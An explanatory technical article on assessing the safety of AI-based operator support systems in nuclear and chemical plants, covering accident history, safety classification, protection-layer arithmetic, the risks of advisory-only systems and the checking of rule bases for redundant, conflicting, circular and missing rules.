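# Safety of intelligent decision-support systems in nuclear and process plant operation

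## What operator support systems do in a control room

An operator support system is software that interprets data from an industrial plant and advises its operators, but leaves decisions to them. Nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical works have tried such systems since the 1980s. The simplest systems rank alarms by importance. More advanced ones identify the fault behind a disturbance, propose the next step of a procedure, or answer questions typed in plain language. Their advice can help a crew stop an accident, but it can also lead the crew to cause one if it is wrong, so somebody has to judge beforehand whether a system is fit for a given plant.

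### The control room

A small crew runs a nuclear reactor from one room, where they monitor the reactor's power, the water levels in several vessels, valve positions, radiation readings, and the pressure, temperature and flow of the water that cools the fuel. Older control rooms display this information on walls of dials and lamps, while newer ones use screens. In a refinery or chemical plant, each operator looks after one section, mostly from screens, and monitors the levels, pressures and temperatures in tanks, furnaces, reactors and distillation columns.

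For most of a shift, automatic controllers make the minute-by-minute adjustments. A level controller, for instance, opens a feed valve slightly when the tank level drops below its set value. The operators supervise, change settings, start and stop equipment and direct colleagues out in the plant. When a measurement crosses a limit, an alarm sounds and a tile lights up or a new line appears on a list. The operator acknowledges the alarm and looks up the written response. After a larger upset, such as a reactor trip (the rapid insertion of control rods that stops the chain reaction) or an accident, a nuclear crew follows emergency operating procedures approved in advance. Many of these procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that the crew can protect the fuel before working out the cause.

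Automatic protection systems work separately from the controllers and without the operators. If reactor power or pressure passes a hard limit, the protection system trips the reactor within seconds. In a chemical plant, the protection system closes feed valves or shuts down a furnace, and relief valves open automatically if the pressure gets too high. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence independently of the others. Operator support systems, by contrast, give advice that affects the plant only when a person acts on it. The plant assigns the software a safety class based on how much safety depends on that advice.

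After a trip, the crew has to keep cooling the nuclear fuel, which goes on producing heat once the chain reaction stops. This heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and still around 1 percent some hours later. Automation can also leave operators badly prepared for the moment they are needed. In *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described how a plant runs well for long periods with little feedback to its operators, then something fails, and stressed, ill-informed people have to make important decisions amid alarms.

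### Detecting, diagnosing, planning, acting

The IAEA's 1998 report divides the work of keeping a plant in a desirable state into monitoring, diagnosis and control, and identifies diagnosis and decision-making as the areas where AI has the greatest potential. Splitting control further into planning a response and carrying it out is useful because software can help or fail at either step.

| Operator's task | What a support system takes in | What it gives out |
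|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Sensor readings, valve positions, alarm limits, the plant's operating mode | Checked readings, ranked or grouped alarms, early warning of a deviation |
| Diagnosing | The pattern of deviations over time, knowledge or a model of the plant | Possible causes, with the evidence for each |
| Planning | The diagnosis, available equipment, procedures, operating limits | The procedure or step that applies, a forecast, the time left |
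| Acting | The chosen step and the plant's response to it | A check that conditions allow the step, and that it had its effect |

Operator support software can compare a tank's flow and level readings and flag a discrepancy long before the level falls far enough to trigger an ordinary low-level alarm. For example, if a tank receives 50 kilograms of water a second and a pump removes 48, its contents should grow by 120 kilograms a minute. If the level gauge shows them shrinking by 180 kilograms a minute, 5 kilograms a second is unaccounted for.

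The balance alone does not identify the cause, because a leak, a faulty flow meter or a drifting level gauge could each explain the missing water. A diagnostic program therefore looks for further evidence, such as the reading on a second gauge or a drain sump that is filling up. Its most useful output is a short list of candidate causes with the readings for and against each. This is harder to read than a single confident answer, but it gives the operator evidence to check. The program should also be able to return "no known fault fits".

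Suppose the leak is real. Closing the tank's outlet would starve the pump of water, so the plan depends on whether a standby pump is available and how much time the crew has. If 9,000 kilograms remain above the level at which the pump begins to draw in air, the crew has 50 minutes at the present leak rate. A support system can work this out and bring up the right procedure. After the operator closes a valve, the same balance shows whether the loss has stopped or the wrong valve was closed.

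Some control rooms use computerised procedures, which appear on a screen and may also read plant data, evaluate steps or issue commands, so the difference between advice and control can be small. The IAEA survey *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) distinguished the two by where a system's output goes. Nearly all the applications it charted ran in "open loop", meaning they advised a human user. A small group, which the agency treated separately, ran in "closed loop" and controlled process plant directly.

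Operator support systems must also be fast. Expert systems, programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge, can slow down as that knowledge grows, and the IAEA's 1998 report noted that the delay became obvious once they ran on live data. The report required a diagnosis to arrive quickly enough to keep up with changes in the plant. In the tank example, a correct diagnosis after an hour comes too late to save the pump.

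### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

The accident that showed the need for such support in nuclear plants began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor tripped as they should. A relief valve had opened to reduce rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but it then stuck open. When a lamp on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. In fact, the lamp went out because the control system had stopped sending the power that held the valve open, whether or not the valve had closed.

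Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut back their flow. The water level read high in the pressuriser, the tank that sets the pressure of the cooling system, and they feared overfilling. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into that tank while the core, about half of which melted, was no longer fully covered by water.

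Wahlstrom (1986), in *The Human Component in the Safety of Complex Systems*, summarised a five-year Nordic research programme on human factors. He attributed the accident to several major and trivial human errors during what should have been a minor disturbance, and listed the problem areas it had highlighted as control room design, operator training and the use of procedures. "Human error" seems a harsh label for people misled by their own control panel, and support systems address the design problem. The plant's instruments showed evidence that the valve was open. The pipe downstream of it was hot, pressure had risen in the tank that collects its discharge, and reactor pressure kept falling. A program that combined these readings could have put the stuck valve at the top of its list of likely causes whatever the lamp showed, though it is harder to know whether the crew would have believed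 it.

Wahlstrom also noted that operating instructions often left the plant's goals and restrictions implicit, and that operators could not work them out from the displays. Better alarms alone would not solve this problem. He wanted information systems that connected each piece of equipment with its purpose, so that a crew could see what a pump was for as well as whether it was running.

The IAEA wrote in 1990 that new computer and control technology had added so many displays and alarm windows to control rooms that they overburdened operators with detail. The agency saw the next step as gathering the data into one well-structured display with priorities, followed by diagnosis, trend analysis and the checking of recovery actions.

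On 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. The control system showed a distillation column's outlet valve as open when it was shut, so liquid built up in the column. About five hours after the lightning, liquid hydrocarbon overfilled a vessel in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

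The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. In guidance on alarm systems, a flood commonly means more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Even if the operators had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

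Alarm floods occur because engineers set alarms one measurement at a time. When a pump stops, flow falls, then pressure, then the level downstream, and perhaps a temperature rises. Each change trips its own alarm, although they all have one cause. A support system can group the resulting alarms under that cause or hold them back, but it may hold back the alarm that mattered. At Milford Haven, as at Three Mile Island, a valve's displayed position was also false. Software that accepts such a signal without checking it will reach the wrong conclusion, so checking the sensors belongs under detection, before any diagnosis begins.

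### Rules, learned models and language models

Rule-based systems came first. Their developers interview experts and write down their knowledge as rules. For example, if the relief valve's discharge pipe is hot and reactor pressure is falling, the valve may be open. The rules and facts form the knowledge base, which is separate from the program that applies them. That program can work forward from readings to conclusions, or backward from a suspected fault to the readings that would confirm it. The IAEA's 1990 report came out of a 1988 meeting, where papers covered real-time monitoring, situation assessment for the SNR-300 reactor and a monitor of essential systems for the Heysham 2 plant. The participants considered the technology mature enough to support users, but ruled out letting it replace them or have authority over them.

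An engineer can read a rule and dispute it, and can trace a conclusion back through the rules that led to it. But the IAEA's 1998 report warned that the decision tree behind a backward-working system can grow enormously and become a major problem to maintain. It also described earlier systems in which plant staff could enter their own rules about causes. Because the rule language was complex, the quality checks were elaborate and the interface was poor, some plant engineers became full-time specialists in writing rules, although the systems had been meant to remove that kind of specialisation. Fuzzy logic, a variant that allows a statement such as "the temperature is high" to be partly true, suited problems like water chemistry, for which engineers could not easily write a complete mathematical model.

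Systems that learn from data need no written rules. Developers give a neural network many labelled examples, such as readings from a hundred simulated leaks, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels closely enough. In the 1990s, according to the IAEA, plants used such networks mainly to clean up signals, detect errors and compress data, though the networks could also classify faults. A trained network can pick out patterns that no expert has put into words, but it gives no list of reasons to inspect. Serious faults are also so rare in real plants that most of its examples have to come from simulators. If the plant in service differs from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift, the network may perform worse than it did in tests.

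The newest operator support systems are built on language models. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word, which enables it to answer questions, summarise records and explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. Developers usually have a search program find relevant plant records and pass them to the model with the question. This is meant to base the model's answers on those records, but the model can still produce a fluent answer that is wrong.

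Real products combine these techniques. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed PRO-AID, a tool that monitors a plant in real time. According to Mint's *Nuclear power is back*, it uses automated reasoning to imitate how an operator questions the plant, and language models to notify staff and explain what seems wrong. Assessors of such a tool have to check the diagnosis and the explanation separately, because a language model could describe a correct diagnosis badly or make a poor one sound convincing.

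### Verification and validation

Every method of checking these systems uses the terms verification, which means checking that the system matches its specification, and validation, which means checking that it does what its users need under realistic plant conditions.

The relief valve lamp at Three Mile Island shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose its specification read: "The lamp shall light when the control system powers the relief valve open, and go out when it stops." To verify the lamp, a technician could switch the power on and off a thousand times, see it respond correctly each time, and rightly pass it. But the operators needed to know whether the valve was closed. A validation test would jam the valve open and check whether a crew at the panel found out. The lamp would fail that test. Further testing against the specification could not have exposed the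 fault, because the specification didn't require the lamp to show the valve's actual position.

The specification for an expert system is often vague initially because the knowledge is in people's heads. In a 1990 report, the IAEA criticized an "often observed casual approach to system development" and asked for the same attention to software engineering as conventional systems get. It also recommended demonstrating new systems on full-scope simulators, which are replicas of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Eight years later, the agency wrote that nobody had yet fully developed a reliable method for verifying and validating expert systems. That finding is old and covers only one family of techniques, but expert systems are the family whose reasoning is easiest to read.

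### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Nuclear plants come in fewer designs than process plants, and their operators hold licences, train regularly on simulators and follow approved procedures. An assessor can therefore specify fairly precisely what a crew should do in a given accident and compare the software's advice with that. Some lessons from one plant also apply to others. Wahlstrom noted that some risks are common to all nuclear plants, while others are specific to one plant.

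Chemical plants vary far more than nuclear plants. One site may refine crude oil in a continuous flow while another makes a dozen products in batches, with a new recipe every few months. Owners replace equipment, change feedstocks and raise output, any of which can make a rule or a trained model out of date. Operator qualifications and procedures differ between companies, and many sites have no simulator that reproduces the whole plant. A test result from one chemical plant therefore applies less well to another, and the work of keeping a system valid starts sooner. However, process plants have more frequent minor upsets, which provide real data on disturbances.

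US reactors are about 42 years old on average, according to Mint, and much of their technology dates from their construction. Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at Argonne, told the paper that the benefit of new tools at such plants does not always clearly justify the cost. A plant may also have to stop generating power for an extended period to install them.

### What US nuclear plants use now

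Most of the AI that has lately reached US nuclear plants searches documents and helps with reports. The evidence comes from an early October 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). According to the article, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and most had accepted, but the language models from two suppliers, Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, so far "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That statement covers only those two companies' language models, and the sources named in the quoted passages work for suppliers.

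Atomic Canyon developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which promotes safety across the industry; the research institute EPRI; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In its August 2026 launch announcement, Atomic Canyon (2026) described two functions that plants had piloted over six months. A Knowledge Assistant answers questions in plain language and cites the source records. An Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of earlier events by meaning rather than by exact wording. NIVA's library includes guides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

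The company had already worked on document search with Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The partners used Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory described models meant to cut the time staff spend searching millions of maintenance records, engineering evaluations, regulations and procedures. For NIVA, the company began by downloading 53 million pages of public data from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to train its models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

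Nuclearn's tools also help plants prepare filings for the federal government and find out how staff solved similar problems in the past. It is unclear how widely the tools are used. The *IEEE Spectrum* article gives more than 65 US partners, while an earlier news report, *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, gave the company's figure as more than 65 reactors worldwide. The two figures are not directly comparable, and neither measures how often people use the software or for what.

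A program that searches documents and reads no plant data is not yet an operator support system by the definition used here, but it can still influence the plant. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way for plant operators to find documents that help them make better decisions and solve problems. An engineer who acts on a wrong answer about a pump carries the error into the plant, even if the software has no connection to the controls. Document tools are also moving closer to operator support. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting function that will guide users through technical questions, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. PRO-AID, which does read plant data, had not entered any commercial nuclear plant by April 2025, according to Mint.

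404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that speakers at an IAEA symposium in December 2025, including a US Department of Energy official, described a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants. But Trey Lauderdale, the chief executive of Atomic Canyon, said in remarks that IT之家 carried that he expects regulation and risk to keep decisions about plant operation with people for a very long time.

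## Deciding how much assurance a support system needs

Before anyone tests an operator support system, an assessor has to write down what the system may do, what follows if its advice is wrong, late or missing, and what else would stop an accident. The answers determine how much evidence the plant should ask for. A week of tests might be enough for a program that sorts old maintenance reports but far too little for one that shows a crew which emergency procedure to open, even if both run on the same computer.

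In the leaking tank example, the support system may list likely causes, but it sends no commands. The statement of its permitted use should also name the operating modes it covers, because flow meters can be inaccurate at the low flows of start-up. If the system wrongly diagnoses a drifting gauge, or identifies the leak too late, the pump draws in air. Giving no advice does less harm, as long as the ordinary low-level alarm still works and the crew still watches for it. The pump may also trip automatically when its inlet pressure falls. That would protect the pump but leave the equipment downstream without the water it needs, so the assessor has to consider the effects on that equipment too.

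Hecht, Hecht and colleagues (1995), in *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems*, based their classification of nuclear safety software on a similar analysis. They wanted requirements to depend on the expected loss when a function fails. This loss depends on the consequences of a complete failure with no protection, the protection available outside the system, and the probability that the system fails. An engineer can work out the first two from the plant's design, but the probability of failure is much harder to establish for software.

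Checking has no natural end. Hecht and colleagues compared it to a medical examination, which finds more problems the longer it lasts but never proves that the patient is healthy. They found no generally applicable data linking the choice of verification method, or the money spent on it, to the reliability of the finished product. Assigning a system to a safety class determines how much checking to do, but it doesn't give a failure probability.

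### Nuclear safety classes

*Nuclear power plants* (2020), the fourth edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61226, sets out a classification scheme for nuclear instrumentation, control and electrical power systems. It first assigns each function to category A, B or C according to its importance to safety. Category A functions, such as tripping the reactor, play the principal role in achieving or maintaining safety. Category B functions complement them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. Functions with no direct safety role fall outside the categories.

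The category of a function then determines the class of the system that performs it, from class 1 for the most important to class 3. The class determines the requirements for reliability, performance, quality assurance and resistance to conditions such as earthquakes. One computer often performs many functions, so an assessor should list them separately. For example, a support system might archive readings, rank alarms and recommend procedures. The most important of these functions determines the class of the whole system unless the designers separate them.

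Classification depends on the consequences of an item's "failure to perform when required" (World Nuclear Association, *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, 2015). That wording suits a pump or a trip circuit, but for a support system the assessor also has to consider the consequences of the software running normally and giving wrong advice.

Designers usually keep advisory systems out of the highest class by giving the category A functions to other equipment. Automatic systems trip the reactor and start emergency cooling, and the crew can follow its approved procedures using separately qualified instruments, so the plant remains safe with the support system switched off. Complexity is another reason to keep advisory systems out of that class. Hecht and colleagues recommended keeping the safety-critical part of any software extremely simple and well isolated, but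 a diagnostic program with thousands of rules, or a language model, is complex and hard to test completely.

However, equipment that only displays information can belong to the highest class. Hecht and colleagues reproduced a comparison that an EPRI working group was evaluating at the time. It placed Type A accident-monitoring instruments in the same top category as the reactor protection system, and supplementary monitoring instruments one category lower. Type A instruments show operators what they need to know to take safety actions that no automatic system will take. If a support system that sends no commands became the only practical way for a crew to recognise the need for such an action, the Type A precedent would be a reason not to give it a low class.

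US practice in 1995 had in effect a single safety class for electrical equipment, called 1E. Hecht and colleagues preferred several levels, partly because of diagnostic software. Self-tests, sensor calibration and similar features often made up more than half the code in a digital safety system, and all of it had to meet the same rules as the code that trips the reactor. A fault in the self-test might cause staff to replace a good component or leave a failed one in place, but leaving a failed one in place would defeat the protection only if redundant parts had also failed.

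They therefore supported a lower class for well-isolated diagnostics. A developer who argues that one program can't disturb another has to show that this still holds when the power is intermittent and the data is severely corrupted, as may happen in an earthquake. The assessor would want to see the same test for a support system on the plant network.

### Stage, component and class

The safety class applies to the system as installed in the plant, but an assessor needs something more detailed to decide which checks to make. EPRI's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) co-funded and published in 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316, used three factors.

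The first factor in deciding how much assurance a system needs is its stage of development, which may be requirements, design or implementation. At the requirements stage there is no program to run, so reviewers look for gaps and contradictions in documents. The second factor is the component being checked, which may be the knowledge base, the inference engine (the program that applies the rules) or another highly reusable part, or conventional software. The assessor may also test the system as a whole. The third factor is the system's class, from 1 to 3, which is based on a judgement of its complexity and the integrity it needs. Class 1 systems need the strictest checking and class 3 systems the least strict.

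The user of the guidelines determines these three things and looks up a matching package. EPRI's edition of the user's manual contains 16 packages. Each package gives the methods to apply, their order, the qualifications the checking team needs, and the criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system. A team that has written the rules for a leak adviser but not yet built the program would therefore use a different package than a team testing the finished software.

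The class also affects how many realistic tests the finished system has to pass. In the guidelines' volume on validation scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller advised that a small change to class 3 software needs the fewest tests. For class 1 software, they wanted enough tests to explore every aspect that could lead to a hazard or a catastrophic failure.

The class numbers in the NRC and EPRI guidelines resemble the IEC's, but they account for complexity as well as importance to safety, while IEC classes are based on importance to safety alone. A plant that relies only on the IEC class could therefore check a system too little. For example, an assistant built on a language model could fall in the lowest IEC class, or outside the scheme altogether, and still warrant strict checking because its answers are hard to predict.

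According to EPRI's summary volume, the guidelines apply to neural networks and conventional software as well as expert systems, because developers write many components of AI systems in ordinary programming languages. Conventional methods worked for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which needed special ones. The argument is weaker for a neural network, where ordinary code performs the calculations but the numbers learned in training determine the answer. Even a perfect check of the code would reveal little about those numbers. The three factors are still useful for such a system if the assessor treats the trained model and its training data as a separate component.

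### From showing a procedure to carrying it out

Computerised procedures show how software needs more evidence as it takes over more of the operator's work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard IEEE 1786 divides these procedures into three types. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) sets out the types from the standard's 2009 version. The last column of this table describes the evidence that each type's abilities would require.

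| Type | What the procedure system can do | What an assessor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select and display a procedure, with links within and between procedures | The text is the approved version, the links lead to the right steps, and a backup is at hand |
| 2 | Also display plant data in the steps, evaluate their logic, and link to controls on a separate system | Also that the data are correct and current, the logic matches the written step, and the crew can detect a wrong result |
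| 3 | Also send commands from controls inside the procedure and, when told to, evaluate a predefined sequence of steps | Also that each command reaches the right equipment, no command goes out unasked, and the operator can safely interrupt a sequence |

A procedure step might tell the crew to start a standby pump if pressure falls below 120 bar. A Type 1 system displays the step, and the operator reads the pressure gauge. A Type 2 system reads the pressure itself and marks the condition as met or not met. A Type 3 system also lets the operator start the pump from the same screen. If the pressure sensor reads 10 bar too high, a Type 2 or Type 3 system may mark the condition as not met when the pump is needed. An operator can still catch the error by checking a second gauge, but has less reason to check when the system has already evaluated the condition.

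Type 2 sends no commands, but it still carries risk. Gertman and colleagues found that computerised procedures can weaken the checks within a crew. With paper procedures, crew members call out the plant's status and the actions to take, so a second person can notice a mistake. When each operator can get the same information from a screen, this exchange may break down. The software can also freeze partway through a procedure, leaving the crew to find its place on paper while the accident continues.

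Type 3 also raises problems of authority. A procedure during a shutdown may take 14 to 18 hours, longer than one shift. Gertman and colleagues knew of a system that gave control of the procedure to one identified operator. If nobody can reassign that control at the change of shift, the next operator may be unable to override the procedure. Gertman and colleagues found no guidance that dealt directly with this case. The 13 guidelines they added include locking a control while one operator is using it and making an automated task's reliability available on demand, which would require the developer to measure that reliability first.

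Their paper reviews guidance and earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it identifies ways support systems can fail but not how often they do. In 2011 it was still unclear how much automation was acceptable in a nuclear plant's procedures. Several researchers they cited advised automating decision support less than gathering and analyzing information, because operators may lose track of the plant's state when the software suggests the wrong decision.

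### Counting protection layers in a process plant

The IEC standard for nuclear plants follows an IAEA requirement to base classification mainly on deterministic methods, which assume that certain accidents occur and identify the functions that deal with them. Probabilities supplement these methods. Process plants rely more on estimates of frequency, and chemical engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis, which estimates how often one particular accident would occur despite all its safeguards.

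The analyst chooses one initiating event and one consequence, such as a failed pressure controller that leads to a burst vessel, then estimates how often the initiating event occurs and lists the protection layers. The layers must be independent of one another and of the initiating event, and the plant must be able to test or audit them. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the event by each layer's probability of failing on demand and compares the result with the company's target.

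For example, suppose a pressure controller fails once every ten years on average. An alarm then sounds, and the operator should close the feed valve, but fails to stop the accident 1 time in 10. If the operator fails, a relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100.

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

On these figures the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years. The operator's figure of 1 in 10 is the usual limit on credit for responding to an alarm, so the response can reduce the estimated frequency by a factor of ten at most. This credit applies only if the alarm is clear, the operator has a written response and enough time to carry it out, and the action works. The operators at Milford Haven, who faced a flood of alarms, lacked these conditions.

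Suppose the company's target is 0.00001 per year, a tenth of the estimate. A supplier offers an AI adviser that detects the pressure rise and advises the operator to close the feed valve. If tests showed that it gave the right advice 9 times in 10, counting it as another layer with a failure probability of 0.1 would, on paper, bring the estimate down to the target.

This would be a mistake, because the adviser depends on the same pressure sensor, operator and feed valve as the alarm response. The credit of ten already covers that whole chain. Suppose that, of every ten failures of the chain, three come from a false or missing sensor reading, four from an operator who misses or misunderstands the alarm, and three from a valve that sticks or closes too late. These proportions are invented, but any similar split leads to the same difficulty. Even if the adviser were never wrong about the readings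 it received and the operator always followed it, it could prevent only the four operator failures. The chain would then fail 6 times in 100 instead of 10, and the accident frequency would fall to 0.00006 per year, still well above the target. In practice, the gain also depends on how often the operator and the adviser make the same mistakes.

A shared sensor can raise the estimate further. If the initiating event is a fault in the pressure sensor that also drives the alarm, the operator's response gets no credit, and the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per year. Adding an adviser that reads the same sensor doesn't change this.

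To reduce the risk by another factor of ten, the plant would need something like a separate sensor connected to a separate shut-off valve that closes without the operator. That is an automatic protection system, and engineers already know how to design and test one. The AI adviser may still be worth having, because picking out the important alarm during an alarm flood could help make the original 1 in 10 realistic, even though it adds no new term to the calculation.

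### Does "advisory only" mean low risk?

Suppliers and plant owners have good arguments for treating an advisory system as low risk. A qualified person considers the advice before acting on it. The protection system works whether the advice is right or wrong, and the old alarms and procedures remain available. When all of this is true, the software can fail without causing much harm. A plant that demanded reactor-trip standards would probably never install it, and the crew would lose any help it could have given.

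But bad advice can also start accidents, which the usual calculation leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that the adviser at the pressure vessel makes 200 recommendations a year and 1 in 100 is wrong. Operators follow one wrong recommendation in ten, and one in ten of those actions would raise the pressure dangerously. That adds 0.02 initiating events a year. Because the operator has just acted on a mistaken picture of the plant, a careful analyst would give no credit for the same operator noticing the alarm. That leaves only the relief valve, so the added accident frequency is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002 per year, which is twice the original estimate for the vessel.

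Different assumptions would change the result, and a plant could reduce the figure by restricting the adviser to recommendations that can't raise the pressure. The calculation at least shows which quantities matter that the label "advisory" doesn't describe: how often the system gives advice, how often the advice is wrong, how often people follow it, and what protection remains if they do.

A support system's advice can also lead operators to disable other layers of protection. A system that endorsed the operators' misreading at Three Mile Island could have encouraged them to cut back the emergency pumps, even if it had no connection to the pumps. The assessor has to check which automatic safeguards an operator can stop and whether the system might recommend stopping one.

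Alarm filtering needs similar care, because an operator who is never shown an important alarm has nothing to question. The label "advisory only" is a reasonable starting point for a program that adds suggestions beside the existing alarms, but a program that replaces those alarms needs stronger evidence that it is safe.

### Placing the safety claim on conventional systems

One response to these difficulties is to use an AI system without relying on it for safety. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) suggested that the safety claim could rest on traditional systems working in parallel. The plant would then have to show that those systems still prevent an accident when the AI gives the worst possible advice.

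Bye's simplest example is a machine-learning controller that regulates the level in a chemical tank. Its inputs and outputs are limited, which Bye calls confinement, so engineers can test it for its intended use. Separate safety systems limit the consequences if it fails. An assistant that answers typed questions is much harder to confine, because operators can ask about anything and the answer can recommend almost any action. The developer could restrict the assistant, for example, by allowing only questions about listed equipment or by letting it point to approved procedures but not write new steps.

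Testing alone can't show that a support system is reliable enough, which strengthens the case for relying on backup. Bye contrasted AI systems that answer correctly 94 percent of the time with nuclear process control, where he put the required failure rates at around one in a million. A 6 percent error rate is 60,000 times as high. Bye gave no unit for the nuclear figure, so the comparison is rough, but better prompts or a few more weeks of testing won't close a gap of that size.

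Hecht and colleagues had reached a compatible view for conventional software. They thought verification and validation could separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones if another function backed up the software, or if the software was very simple and other parts of the plant could limit the effects of its failure. For a function that was neither simple nor backed up, they judged that verification and validation could not yet do this. They proposed adding a second implementation that worked differently, such as tripping a reactor on temperature as well as on neutron flux. For an AI adviser, an ordinary alarm on a different measurement could qualify, but a second copy of the same model would not.

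The plant also has to keep the backup usable. If managers remove old displays because the new assistant seems good enough, or crews stop practising without it, the claim gradually comes to depend on the AI, although no document records the change. The assessor should list the displays, alarms, staff and skills that the claim depends on, and treat any reduction in them as a reason to repeat the assessment.

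Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly affect the plant's state in real time, including the operators. Engineers who use a language model to search reports of past events are normally outside that loop and have time to check what they find. If the plant connects the same search tool to a system that advises operators online, he would treat it as an advisory system inside the loop. Document assistants such as NIVA would then need a new assessment, even if their software had not changed.

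## Checking the rules of a knowledge-based system

Once a plant has decided how much evidence it needs, the assessor can start with the knowledge base of the rule-based adviser. Much of this work can be done by static verification, which doesn't require running the adviser. Engineers, often using a checking program, compare the rules with one another and with their source documents. This removes errors that would otherwise take up time in later, more expensive tests.

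Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. When the readings satisfy all the conditions, the rule "fires" and the program adds the conclusion to its facts. The new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, so rules can form chains.

The five rules below, invented for illustration, are for a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, water from the core flows through thin tubes in the steam generators and boils separate, clean water outside the tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactivity reaches the steam lines. If a pipe breaks elsewhere in the reactor's cooling system, radioactivity usually reaches the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Either leak can lower the reactor's pressure.

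1. If reactor pressure is low and containment radiation is high, there is a pipe leak.
2. If reactor pressure is low, containment radiation is high and steam-line radiation is normal, there is a pipe leak.
3. If reactor pressure is low and steam-line radiation is high, there is a tube leak.
4. If there is a tube leak, isolate the leaking steam generator.
5. If there is a pipe leak, keep every steam generator in service to help cool the core.

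When pressure is low, steam-line radiation is high and containment radiation is normal, rule 3 fires and adds "tube leak" to the facts. This triggers rule 4, and the system advises the crew to isolate the steam generator. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but the set contains a subsumed rule, a contradiction and a gap.

### Redundant, conflicting, circular and missing rules

In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) used formal logic to define the common defects of a rule base, which they called anomalies, so that a program could find them from the form of the rules alone.

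A rule is redundant if removing it would not change the system's final conclusions for any permitted readings. For example, an engineer might add a sixth rule that goes straight from low pressure and high steam-line radiation to isolating the steam generator. Rules 3 and 4 already lead to that conclusion, so the new rule is redundant. Preece and colleagues noted that designers sometimes add such shortcuts for speed. A shortcut becomes dangerous if someone later corrects rule 3 but forgets to change the shortcut as well.

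A subsumed rule reaches the same conclusion as another rule but has extra conditions. It is redundant because the other rule fires whenever it does. To find subsumed rules, a checker compares rules in pairs, and a set of five rules has only ten pairs. For each pair, it first compares the conclusions. If they match, it tests whether one rule's conditions include all of the other's. CHECK, a program that Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, recorded each comparison in tables as same, different, subset, superset or conflict.

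Rules conflict when permitted readings lead to conclusions that cannot both hold. A person has to tell the checker which conclusions are incompatible. Here an engineer would declare that the crew can't isolate one steam generator while keeping all of them in service. CHECK would still miss the contradiction between rules 4 and 5, because it reported a conflict only if two rules had the same conditions.

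KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, went further by tracing each conclusion back through the rules to the readings that produce it. Applied to the example, this method gives:

- isolate the leaking steam generator: low pressure and high steam-line radiation
- keep every steam generator in service: low pressure and high containment radiation

The next step is to combine the two sets of readings. Low pressure can occur with high radiation in both places, so the system could give both pieces of advice at once.

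A circular set of rules leads from a conclusion back to one of the conditions needed to reach it. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "if there is a pipe leak, containment radiation is high" in case the radiation monitor fails. Rule 1 already uses high radiation as a condition for concluding that there is a pipe leak, so each rule now depends on the other's conclusion. To find the loop, a checker links each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion, then follows the links to see whether any path returns to its start. The loop does no harm while the monitor works, but if the monitor fails, these two rules alone cannot establish that radiation is high.

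A rule is missing if some permitted set of readings produces no final conclusion. The Rule Checker Program, which Stanford University developed in 1982, arranged the rules in a table and looked for combinations of values that no rule covered. The example has three readings that can each take two values, which gives eight combinations.

| Reactor pressure | Containment radiation | Steam-line radiation | Rules that fire | Advice |
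|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Normal | 1, 2, 5 | Keep every steam generator in service |
| Low | Normal | High | 3, 4 | Isolate the leaking steam generator |
| Low | High | High | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Both of the above, which contradict each other |
| Low | Normal | Normal | None | None |
| Normal | Any | Any | None | None (four combinations) |
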